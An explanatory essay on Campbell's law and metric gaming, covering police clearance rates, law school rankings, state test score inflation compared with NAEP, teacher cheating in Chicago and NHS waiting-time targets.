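# Campbell's law, reactive measures and performative prediction

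## What Campbell's law says and what it leaves open

Campbell's law is a generalisation in social science that when officials use a number to judge people or institutions, those being judged gain a reason to move the number, and both the number and the work behind it can suffer. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell stated it in the 1970s, and one of his examples was policing. Some police departments in the United States had to answer for their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved, and a low rate brought pressure from administrators and the public. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, reported, following the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, that officers failed to record citizens' complaints or put off recording them until they had solved the crime. This was hard to check because no independent record of the complaints existed.

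The clearance rate also affected plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor and a defendant agree on a charge and a punishment in return for a guilty plea. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the police department's rate. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. The statistic was defined loosely enough to allow this. According to *The Effect of the Police on Crime*, a crime cleared by arrest "is whatever the police say it is", and the police may count other offences that a suspect admits.

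### Two claims in one sentence

Campbell's law is one sentence in a long paper. Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. He presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and Dartmouth College issued the text in December 1976. The paper is mainly about evaluation research, then a young field that tried to find out whether social programmes worked. Most of its pages deal with experiments, statistical pitfalls and administrators who do not want their programmes evaluated. The law comes near the end, under a heading about the corrupting effect of indicators.

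Campbell called the sentence "two laws", and one effect can occur without the other. The first law is that a metric, meaning a number that someone uses to judge or decide about a person, institution or system, stops revealing the underlying quality it should reveal. According to studies that Campbell cites, the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, as police under-recorded offences or moved them into less serious categories. The second law is that using the metric distorts the work being measured. In a government employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the clients who most needed help. The count of placements could be accurate even as the service got worse.

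Often an indicator becomes less informative and also changes the behavior it measures, as the "body count" did in the Vietnam War. The American military adopted this count of the dead left on the battlefield to replace its unbelievable estimates of enemy casualties. The count looked more conservative and easier to verify. Commanders then used it to rate individual units, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside older ones such as holding territory. Campbell tied the massacre of villagers at My Lai to this pressure.

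Campbell thought that stakes drive the corruption of a metric, where the stakes are how much the measured party gains from a higher value. Chicago's elections had elaborate safeguards and its census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while officials had until recently made little political use of the census.

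### Reactive measures

The law reflects an older concern in Campbell's work on research methods. Psychologists call a measure reactive when taking it changes the thing measured, and they call the effect reactivity. A volunteer weighed at the start of a diet study may eat less because of the weighing, and a researcher who credits the diet will be wrong. Campbell and others recommended also looking for nonreactive measures, such as records that organisations keep for their own purposes, since the people in those records do not know that a researcher will one day read them.

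Seidman and Couzens argued in *Getting the Crime Rate Down* that police statistics are poor measures of crime and are not notably nonreactive either, even though police departments and the FBI compile them in the normal course of business. They quoted Campbell's 1969 warning that "politically motivated changes in record keeping" would follow once records served publicly as social indicators. This extends the original idea of reactivity. In the diet study, the act of weighing itself causes the problem, whereas counting crimes did limited harm until much depended on the count.

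### Goodhart, Lucas and the question of priority

Two economists reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He had noticed that central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and that this measure's link to income then tended to break down the most. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

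In 1976, Robert Lucas gave a reason that is now called the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated from past data reflects the decisions people made under past policy, so a government that adopts a new policy to exploit the relationship also changes the decisions that produced it. The usual example is the statistical link between high inflation and low unemployment, which governments could not rely on once they tried to reduce unemployment by raising inflation.

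Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first is mildly disputed. Goodhart was in print a year before Campbell's paper, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, judge that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell before Goodhart. The case for Campbell rests partly on the Visegrád version of 1974 and partly on *Reforms as Experiments*, in which Campbell (1969) warned that administrators would sabotage measurement in every way open to them if it threatened their privacy. This warning is recognisably the claim about corrupted records. The claim about distorted work is explicit in the 1976 text. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) notes that Lucas also acknowledged that his main point was not entirely original.

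Goodhart and Lucas wrote about a relationship between variables that stops holding. Campbell also argued that using a measure to make decisions tends to distort the work it monitors, such as policing or teaching. The version most people now quote, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997, is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's wording, "the more ... the more", describes a matter of degree, so a metric that has lost some of its accuracy may still be worth having.

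### Predictions that change their own outcome

People's responses to a number can make it more accurate rather than less. In the standard example, which the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave in 1948, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it has lent most of that money out and cannot pay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that is false when first made but comes true because people believe it and act on it.

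The opposite case is a self-defeating prediction, one that fails because people act on it. If a radio station forecasts a heavy jam on the main road and enough drivers take another route, the main road stays clear. The forecaster may have been right about what would have happened without the broadcast.

Both cases show that it is hard to judge a prediction by whether it came true. The rumour about the bank proved correct and the traffic forecast proved wrong, yet the forecast had better grounds. Metrics that work as predictions raise the same difficulty. A lender who rates an applicant as risky and so charges higher interest makes the loan harder to repay. If the borrower then defaults, the default looks like proof that the rating was good.

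### Three ways for a test score to rise

Suppose a school district pays its schools according to their average score on a yearly mathematics test, and the average goes up by ten points. This could have happened in three ways.

Somebody may have altered the record. A teacher can correct the answer sheets after the pupils have gone home, or a head teacher can arrange for the weakest pupils to be away on the day. Staff can also inflate gains without forging anything. Campbell passed on rumours about compensatory education, the extra teaching that American schools gave to disadvantaged children. Some staff were said to have run the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain looked bigger. Others reportedly admitted only the lowest scorers to the programme. A very low score is usually due in part to bad luck, which tends not to recur, so the average of such a group will normally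 rise at the next test even without any teaching. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Alternatively, teachers may have shifted their teaching towards what the test counts. They drill the kinds of question that come up every year, drop the topics that never do, and use time meant for history lessons. The pupils' answers are their own, but the score now overstates their knowledge of mathematics as a whole, because the test samples only a few topics and teachers concentrate on those. Law schools have similarly concentrated on the items that go into published rankings.

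The remaining possibility is that the underlying quality improved, meaning that the pupils know more mathematics, including the parts the test left out. The district wanted to pay only for this kind of improvement, but it can't tell from the ten points alone how they came about.

The line between drilling and teaching is not always sharp. In an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught undereducated children with teaching machines, and the school authorities paid them according to each pupil's gain in test score. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They argued in their defense that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that one test. Most people found this scandalous, but Campbell reported continuing debate over tutoring children on similar items from other tests. A month of practice on fractions does teach fractions, but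 whether that counts as improvement depends on how broadly the district defines the quality it wants. A district that has never settled this will have trouble explaining what the contractors did wrong.

Campbell thought that tests might well be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lost that value when the score became the goal of the teaching. The law does not specify the proportions of the three routes. A bonus that prompts some cheating and a good deal of drilling may also prompt some teachers to teach better without contradicting the law.

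### What the law leaves open

Campbell took his evidence seriously but described it as "predominantly anecdotal", and at least one of his cases fits the law poorly. He named the cost-of-living index among the indicators that had already become recognised tools of political decision, but a few pages later he listed it, with the census, among those that seemed relatively immune to distortion, so heavy use does not always corrupt an indicator. A likely reason is that the shopkeepers whose prices go into the index have almost nothing to gain from moving the national figure and little power to do so, whereas the police department both supplied its own clearance rate and was held accountable for it. Sidorkin (2016), in *Campbell’s Law and the Ethics of Immensurability*, also treats the law as holding under certain conditions.

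The law predicts that accuracy will fall as use grows, but it doesn't specify how far. Measuring the fall requires a number for accuracy. A common choice is R-squared, the share of the variation in quality that the metric accounts for. An R-squared of 1 means that each pupil's knowledge can be predicted exactly from the score, while at 0 a straight-line prediction from the score is no better than guessing the average for everyone.

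A small invented example shows how R-squared behaves. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let pupils' knowledge of mathematics have a variance of 100, and let luck on the day, unrelated to knowledge, add another 25 to the variance of the scores. The scores then have a variance of 125, and R-squared is 100/125, or 0.8. Now bring in coaching that raises scores without raising knowledge:

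| Coaching | Rise in the average score | Variance of the scores | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 125 | 0.80 |
| 10 points for every pupil | 10 | 125 | 0.80 |
| 20 points for a random half of pupils, none for the rest | 10 | 225 | 0.44 |

The average rises by ten points in both coached cases. When every pupil gains the same amount, the scores separate strong pupils from weak ones as well as before, and a district that knows about the ten points can subtract them. When half the pupils gain twenty, the district can no longer tell whether a high score reflects knowledge or coaching. The scores lose information in the second case because pupils differ in gaming ability, which is how far a given party can raise its metric, for a given reward, without raising the underlying quality.

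However, R-squared covers only the first of Campbell's two claims. If coaching raises everyone's score by ten points, R-squared stays at 0.8, even if the coaching replaced a term of history lessons.

The size of the effect also depends on how much it costs people to change the number. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model this with a prediction formula that analysts fit to honest data and then apply to people who can pay to alter their own inputs. The resulting error depends on how steeply the cost of altering an input rises.

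Campbell's sentence describes people responding to a metric, but the people who use the metric can respond too. Suppose the district discovers the coaching, trusts the scores less and cuts the bonus. Coaching now pays less, so teachers do less of it. The scores then become more informative, which gives the district reason to rely on them again. This cycle may continue for years, or it may settle at a moderate bonus and a moderate amount of coaching. Economists call that outcome an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing what they do, given what everyone else is doing.

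An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If every school coaches equally, they rank in the same order as if none did, and the hours spent coaching are wasted. Yet a school that stopped on its own would drop in the ranking, so they all continue. Whether the loop between a metric and the response to it settles depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Campbell's law does not address whether or where it settles, or how much information the metric still gives about the underlying quality when the measured party can shift it.

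## How being observed and ranked changes behaviour

People sometimes change what they do because somebody is watching, even if nothing depends on the result. Social scientists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 to see whether better light made people work faster. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the rooms got dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention. If that account were right, much of the distortion Campbell attributed to stakes might happen without them.

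### Observation without a reward

The factory's own records don't support the story. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the lighting data, long thought lost, in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and analysed them. The data cover three rooms of women who assembled switches and wound coils of wire. The engineers changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so workers first used the new lighting on Mondays. Output was higher on those Mondays than on the Saturdays before, but it rose just as much when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday was always a slow day. Comparing only the days just before and after a lighting change would therefore have made output seem to respond every time.

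The longer trends are also ambiguous. In the first year, output peaked about 10 per cent above its starting level and fell when the experiment paused for the summer, which looks like a response to attention. In the second round, the engineers experimented in only one room, but output rose in the other two as well, and it fell in all three the next summer.

Levitt and List found traces of a smaller effect. Output was 3 to 4 per cent higher during experiments than before them, after they allowed for trends, weather and the amount of light. The difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room, month and year. That stricter comparison would miss a response that built up over many months, so they leave the question open.

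*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies that compared people who were being studied, or studied more closely, with people who were not. In some studies participants only answered questions about their own behaviour, while in others researchers watched them or told them that somebody was watching. Fourteen studies had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person voted, and these gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.17 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). At that ratio, if 50 people in 100 would do something unobserved, about 54 would do it when observed.

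The results behind that average vary widely. In the randomised trials, which give the most trustworthy comparisons, the odds ratio was only 1.06, and the confidence interval included no effect. McCambridge and colleagues doubted that the studies were all measuring the same thing. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, a later review by Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), shows the same pattern more sharply. The odds ratio was 1.41 across all 15 studies, but 1.04 in the eight with stronger evidence and 1.79 in the seven with weaker evidence. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from poor study design.

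The effect may also fade as people get used to being observed. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies in which 15 per cent of participants said that a camera had changed their behaviour. In six studies, people grew more comfortable the longer the camera stayed. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and people may not notice small changes in their own behaviour.

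### Turning law schools into one list

An effect of this size could spoil a clinical trial, but it would hardly reorganise an institution. The people who run American law schools say that rankings by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* have reorganised theirs. The magazine has ranked the schools every year since 1990, and applicants, employers and university presidents all read the results.

Sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how law schools responded to being ranked. By the mid-2000s they had done 135 in-depth interviews with deans, admissions and careers staff, and professors at more than 50 schools. Their main article, *Rankings and Reactivity*, appeared in 2007. Their later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 interviews, according to Higher Ed Dive. They attribute the schools' reactions to two mechanisms, commensuration and the self-fulfilling prophecy.

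Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts on one scale. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) describes how the magazine did this at the time. The magazine scored each school on reputation, admissions selectivity, graduates' employment and faculty resources. It then multiplied each score by a weight, added up the results and rescaled the totals so that the top school had 100. If Yale came top with 22 raw points and the University of Alabama had 10.4, Alabama's published score would be 47.3. The magazine gave the top 50 schools a numbered rank and divided the remaining 130 or so into three tiers.

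In a ranking based on points, a law school that trains lawyers for small towns in its own state and one that trains law professors differ only in how many points they have. The weights used to calculate the points have no deeper justification. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, built a website where applicants could set their own weights, and even small changes reordered the schools. One of the sample rankings in Espeland and Sauder's *Rating the Rankings* (2009) rewards schools for having a Tibetan restaurant within 600 metres.

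Ranking schools on a single scale also creates differences that hardly existed before. Sauder and Lancaster reconstructed the scores for 2000 to 2003 and found that they formed roughly a bell curve, with most schools close together in the middle. The magazine set the boundaries between tiers within this middle group, so a trivial change in score could move a school into another tier. Between 1994 and 2003, about 68 per cent of the schools given a numerical rank changed rank in a typical year, and Sauder and Lancaster attribute most of these changes to statistical noise.

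### How a rank can come true

A small change in a school's score can start a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a law school drops a tier in a magazine's ranking because its score slipped by a fraction of a point. Applicants take the drop for a real decline, and some of the strongest go elsewhere. Employers may recruit fewer of its graduates, and alumni may give less. The next class then has lower scores on the LSAT, the standard law school entrance test, and more trouble finding jobs. Both count in later rankings, so the school stays in the lower tier or falls further. The lower rank is now accurate, even though it may have been an accident when the magazine first printed it.

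An administrator whose school had fallen into the third tier described the process to Espeland and Sauder as "a vicious cycle". Students asked why they should come to a third-tier school, and employers asked why they should hire from one. Schools also act in anticipation of this. Many deans thought the ranking was poor but still organised their work around it because they believed everybody else would act on it.

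Espeland and Sauder report three kinds of effect inside the schools, one of which was that schools moved money towards whatever the formula counted. Reputation surveys made up 40 per cent of the score, so many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for people at other law schools who might fill in the survey. Most of the administrators admitted that they seldom read the brochures they received, and one dean put them straight into the recycling. The administrators would have preferred to spend the money on salaries, scholarships or lower tuition, but were afraid their schools would fall in the rankings if they stopped. Schools also shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high LSAT scores.

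Careers staff also spent much more time finding out whether every graduate had a job, and less time counselling students or getting to know employers. Some felt torn over whether to advise a student to wait for a better job or to accept the first offer in time to be counted as employed. Staff who failed to improve the employment figures could lose their jobs.

Schools also gamed the rankings. Some encouraged people with no chance of admission to apply, so that the school could reject more applicants and look more selective. Others temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates, or asked professors to take leave in the spring because the magazine used the autumn ratio of students to staff. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, which raised the share of alumni who gave.

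Schools could also move students with low test scores into part-time or evening programmes, which kept those scores out of the published figure. Schools without such a programme couldn't do this, so some schools could game the metric more than others, and such differences make a metric less informative. *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, a statistical study of the ranking years, concludes that two well-known tricks for raising a school's median score appeared to work.

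### What one place is worth

Interviews are good evidence that these practices existed, because a careers director knows how the staff spend their days. Interviews are weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed schools' behaviour, because an administrator can't easily say what the school would have done without it. The ranking covered every accredited law school, so there were no unranked schools for comparison. Deans also had a motive to blame the magazine for unpopular decisions.

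Sauder and Lancaster put numbers on one part of the story, the applicants' response. They used data on admissions from 1996 to 2003 and compared each school with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences such as location or an old reputation. They also allowed for the school's size and for national swings in applications. These are their estimates for the top 50 schools:

| Outcome | Change when a school ranks one place higher |
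|---|---|
| Number of applications | about 19 more |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or above | up 0.13 percentage points |
| Share of admitted applicants who enrol | up 0.18 percentage points |
| Share of applicants the school admits | down 0.20 percentage points |

The effects are statistically significant but small. Comparing a school with itself over time also doesn't rule out every other explanation, since a popular new dean could improve both its rank and its applications in the same year.

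Sauder and Lancaster also tested whether a school's applicants predict its later rank. They found that an extra percentage point of applicants with high LSAT scores was associated with a later rank about half a place better, and they describe the result as a spiral. Multiplying their estimates, however, implies that through applicants alone, a fall in rank gets slightly worse and then stops. A school that falls ten places loses about 1.3 percentage points of its high-scoring applicants, which lowers it by roughly another 0.6 of a place. That loss leads to a further fall of about 0.04 of a place the next time round. The arithmetic is rough and leaves out employers, donors and university budgets, which could add to the feedback.

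The effect in Sauder and Lancaster's own example is also modest. The University of Akron's law school rose from the fourth tier to the third in 2000, and its applications then rose by 8 per cent, from 1,062 to 1,150. Applications to schools that stayed in the fourth tier rose by 5 per cent on average, so the promotion may have brought in about 30 extra applications. Across all schools, Sauder and Lancaster found no significant difference in applications between the third and fourth tiers.

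Later research on applicants also points to a weak effect. The law professors Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan compared each school's change in rank with the change in its appeal to students a year later, measured by where students enrolled. They found no strong correlation in either direction, according to Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024). The headline overstates this finding. A reply in Bloomberg Law's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren’t Useful Anymore to Applicants* suggests that a new rank may take more than a year to affect a school's intake, and Frye and Ryan accept this is possible. An effect as small as the one Sauder and Lancaster measured would also be hard to see in a simple correlation.

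A school's position in the rankings may matter more to applicants than a small change in rank. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) discusses a study of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, and reports that students care about rank mainly at the very top (Harvard, Stanford and Yale). Further down, they weigh rank against price and location. *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores* likewise finds that students choosing among less famous schools will accept a somewhat lower-ranked school for lower tuition.

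The ranking might also be self-fulfilling if professors answering the reputation survey graded unfamiliar schools by their last published rank. The evidence for this is weak. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 2001 study by Richard Schmalbeck, who found that a school's drop in rank did not lower its reputation score in the following year's survey.

Schools seem to have reacted more strongly to rankings than the applicants whose reaction they feared. This is understandable, because a dean can see a drop in the published rankings but can't see how few students the school will lose as a result, and trustees and university presidents may punish the dean for the drop anyway.

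### The withdrawals of 2022 and the new formula

In November 2022 Yale announced that it would stop supplying data to the magazine, and many other leading schools followed. The American Bazaar reports that the boycotters argued the ranking was bad for student diversity and affordability, which were already familiar complaints. The LSAT score alone made up about an eighth of the formula, which gave schools a reason to spend scholarship money on high scorers instead of poor students.

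*U.S. News* continued to rank the law schools that boycotted it, relying more on figures that every accredited school must report to the American Bar Association. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists thirteen schools that were still boycotting in the 2025–26 edition, including Yale, Stanford and Harvard. All thirteen ranked fourteenth or better.

The magazine did change the formula. The older weights below come from Sauder and Lancaster. The newer ones come from Blueprint Prep's *2026 U.S. News Law School Rankings Recap*, which lists ten factors for the 2025 edition.

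| What the formula counts | Early 2000s | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity (test scores, grades, acceptance rate) | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar examination results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

Jobs and results on the bar examination, which law graduates must pass before they can practise, now outweigh everything else in the rankings. The LSAT, the entrance test, counts for only 5 per cent, but its real influence may have fallen by less than its weight. A 1998 study by Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton, which Sauder and Lancaster cite, found that schools' median LSAT scores alone could account for 90 per cent of the differences in rank, far more than the test's official weight. Schools with high-scoring students tend to do well on the other factors too. These students are also more likely to pass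 the bar examination, so a school that cares about its bar results still has a reason to pay to attract them.

The new formula has made the list less stable. Leading schools have very similar employment and bar results, and The Law Reporters' *Stanford Overtakes Yale to Claim Top Spot* notes that small changes in them can now move a school several places. In April 2026 Yale lost first place for the first time since 1990, and Stanford took it alone. Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Dethrones Yale as Top Law School* (2026) attributes the change to employment and bar results. Georgetown fell from 14th to 18th and Berkeley from 13th to 16th. Berkeley's dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, said that the formula had changed but the school had not changed in any meaningful way.

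Other academics seem to agree. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings And Overall Rankings* (2026) shows that, in the same edition, Berkeley tied for fifth in reputation among law schools, eleven places above its overall rank, and Harvard tied for second in reputation but came sixth overall. Reputations have so far held up while the ranks moved, much as Schmalbeck found a generation earlier.

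The U.S. News law school ranking has lost some standing, but schools still pay attention to it. In a 2026 survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, reported in the ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*, 58 per cent of law school admissions officers thought the ranking had lost some prestige in the last couple of years, compared with 62 per cent in 2025 and 51 per cent in 2023. Most schools still take part, according to Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip On Legal Academia's Soul* (2026). Even a school that boycotts the ranking may follow the results. The University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026), reported that the university's law school had regained fourth place in the fourth year after the school announced that it would stop submitting data.

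### Whether students gained

Most of the administrators Espeland and Sauder interviewed thought the ranking did more harm than good, but a few disagreed. One dean said a law school could once make grand claims about itself without any figures, and that now "it's harder to pull the wool over people's eyes". Applicants were about to borrow a great deal of money and had little other information to guide them. Staff who chased every graduate for an answer about jobs had less time for counselling, but they produced employment figures that applicants could use.

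The legal scholar Russell Korobkin has argued that a ranking needn't be accurate to be useful. If the best students and the best employers both look to the top of the same list, they find each other. This defends the list as a meeting point but not as a measure of teaching. The list can also serve this purpose without schools spending anything to improve their positions. A school can rise only if another falls, and when it wins a strong applicant with a scholarship, some other school loses that applicant. *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores* compares the contest to an arms race for this reason.

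Jobs are different because more of one school's graduates can find work without another school's graduates losing it, at least when employers are hiring. Morriss and Henderson, in *Measuring Outcomes*, found large average gains in reported employment rates between 1997 and 2006 in all four tiers. Some of that rise may reflect better careers advice, but schools were also tracing more of their graduates and giving some of them temporary jobs. It isn't possible to tell from the employment rate alone how much each of these contributed.

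The current law school ranking formula rewards results that students care about, which is an improvement on rewarding schools for their promotional brochures. But a school can still raise its bar passage rate either by teaching better or by turning away applicants who look likely to fail, and it gets the same credit in the ranking either way.

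## How distortion is detected, and how large it is

Researchers can often separate real improvement from distortion by using a second measure of the same quality that carries no stakes. For example, a district that pays schools for their scores on a yearly mathematics test could give some of the same pupils another mathematics test that affects nobody's pay, so teachers would have no reason to drill for it. If scores on both tests rise by ten points, the pupils have probably learned more mathematics. If only scores on the rewarded test rise, the gain is not real. Often scores on the second test rise too, but by less. A rise of ten points on the rewarded test and four on the other suggests that about four points are learning and six are inflation.

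This comparison works only if the two tests cover the same mathematics. If the test tied to payments has many questions on fractions and the other mostly covers geometry, good teaching of fractions will raise the first score more than the second, and the difference will look like inflation. The comparison also can't show what caused a false gain, because drilling and forged answers produce the same gap.

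### State tests and the national test

In the United States, the second measure is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The federal government gives this test every two years to a sample of pupils, typically about 1,750 from about 100 schools for each state, grade and subject. It reports results for states and large city districts but not for single schools, so a teacher has little to gain from a higher score. State tests cover nearly every pupil, and states use the results to hold schools to account.

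The education researcher Daniel Koretz did much of the early work on this comparison. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) asked whether Kentucky's large gains on its own test reflected real learning or inflation. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* compared the Texas state test with NAEP after researchers who had given their own tests in a small sample of the state's schools happened to notice an odd relationship between those scores and the state's.

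*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that Koretz and others have found substantial gaps between trends in state test scores and NAEP scores. It cites two earlier estimates that pooled several states. Across 26 states, state scores grew faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.08 standard deviations between 2003 and 2005, and the gap was the same size over two-year periods in four states in the 1990s. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

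*Two Watches* covers reading and mathematics scores from all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2009 to 2024. reardon and colleagues dropped any period in which a state had changed its test or its pass marks, and left out the years around the pandemic. That removed about half of the possible comparisons. In the rest, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. On a test that stayed the same for a decade, this would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation, although states seldom keep a test that long.

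Some of the gap may be harmless. State tests follow the state's own curriculum and NAEP doesn't, so pupils can make real progress that only the state test measures. The rest could come from teaching to the test, from extra attention to pupils near the pass mark, or from cheating.

Analysts can subtract a gap that is the same in every state, such as one caused by coaching that lifts all scores equally, but gaps that differ between states obscure which states improved most. Estimates of the correlation between true gains on the two tests range from about 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the years and on how much error the state tests contain. True gains on one test therefore explain between about a quarter and four-fifths of the variance in true gains on the other.

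NAEP tests so few pupils that about half of the variation in states' two-year NAEP trends is sampling error. State test scores are inflated but more precise, and reardon and colleagues conclude that, once adjusted for bias and noise, they can sometimes estimate a state's true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP trend does.

The way states report results can also create a gap where none exists. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warned that many comparisons mix up the trend with the choice of pass mark or score scale. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation on two tests. The pass rate rises by 4 percentage points on the first test, where the pass mark is the original average, but by only 1.4 points on the second, where the pass mark is one and a half standard deviations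 higher. Someone comparing only the pass rates would conclude that the first test's results were inflated, even though the gains are identical.

### Real gains under the same law

Even if state scores were inflated, NAEP scores may also have risen. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2009) looked for such gains after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, which extended test-based accountability to schools across the country. Some states already had accountability systems, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared the change in NAEP trends in those states with the change in states that were new to accountability, because a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the law with the effects of anything else that changed in those years.

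By 2007, No Child Left Behind had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil at the median to about the 59th percentile. Both weak and strong pupils gained. Eighth-grade mathematics scores improved somewhat, mostly among low achievers, but there was no sign of improvement in reading in either grade. A later paper, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010), found that the mathematics gains went particularly to younger pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds.

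The inflation in those years may have been of a similar size. If state scores had kept rising faster than NAEP scores by 0.08 every two years, the excess between 2003 and 2007 would have been 0.16. The 0.16 and the 0.22 are only roughly comparable, since the 0.22 applies to one grade and subject and the 0.08 is an average over many. Still, the rise in fourth-grade state mathematics scores in those years probably included a good deal of both real improvement and inflation. In reading, where Dee and Jacob found no gain, a rise in state scores deserved more suspicion.

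### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

To measure cheating separately from drilling, researchers have to look at how pupils answered. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt built an algorithm that searched Chicago public school test records for classrooms where an adult had probably changed the answers. It combined unexpected swings in a class's scores with suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers.

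Either sign alone can have an innocent explanation. A very good teacher may produce a large jump in scores, though pupils should keep most of that gain a year later, whereas forged points disappear when the class moves to an honest teacher. Pupils who learned the same mistaken method will give the same wrong answers. Both signs in the same classroom are much harder to explain innocently. Suppose 5 per cent of honest classes have an unusual swing in scores, 5 per cent have unusual answers, and the two are unrelated. Then only one honest class in 400 will have both. If 3 per cent of all classes have both, somebody probably tampered with the answers in most of those classes.

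Jacob and Levitt concluded that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. NBER's account of their work, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, puts the share at 3 to 5 per cent. An early version of the research, which The Chicago Reporter described, found about 2 per cent between 1993 and 1999, or roughly 700 cases. All these figures are probably underestimates, because a teacher who changes a few scattered answers leaves little trace.

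According to the early version, cheating explained at most a tenth of the city's rise in test scores. The rest could have come from learning or drilling, and an algorithm that detects forged answers can't distinguish between the two.

Cheating also increased with the stakes, as Campbell would have expected. It rose when the city began putting low-scoring schools on probation, and Jacob and Levitt found that it responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives. They consider rules with a sharp cutoff especially risky. A school just below the cutoff can escape the penalty by changing a handful of answers, far fewer than a school well below it would have to change.

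### Waiting times in England

In the early 2000s the British government set targets for the National Health Service in England and backed them with threats. It rated each trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or ambulances, from zero to three stars. The government publicly named trusts with no stars as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. Trusts with three stars received praise and more independence. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 per cent of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a health economics research organisation.

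Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared this regime with Soviet planning, which also worked at first. They argued that the regime rested on two doubtful assumptions: that the measured part of health care could stand for the whole, and that gaming did not matter. An eight-minute rule makes gaming a particular concern. An ambulance that takes eight minutes and ten seconds counts as a failure, just like one that takes half an hour, but a small change to its recorded time can turn it into a success.

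Early evidence pointed to both improvement and gaming. By 2002, hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, which had similar funding and goals but lacked England's penalties. Yet work at CHI, the health service inspectorate, suggested that English hospitals and ambulance services were gaming their ratings, according to an LSE summary of Bevan's research. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a BMJ article, lists four possible situations behind a met target, of which only the first is free of problems, and argues that neither the government nor the public can tell them apart.

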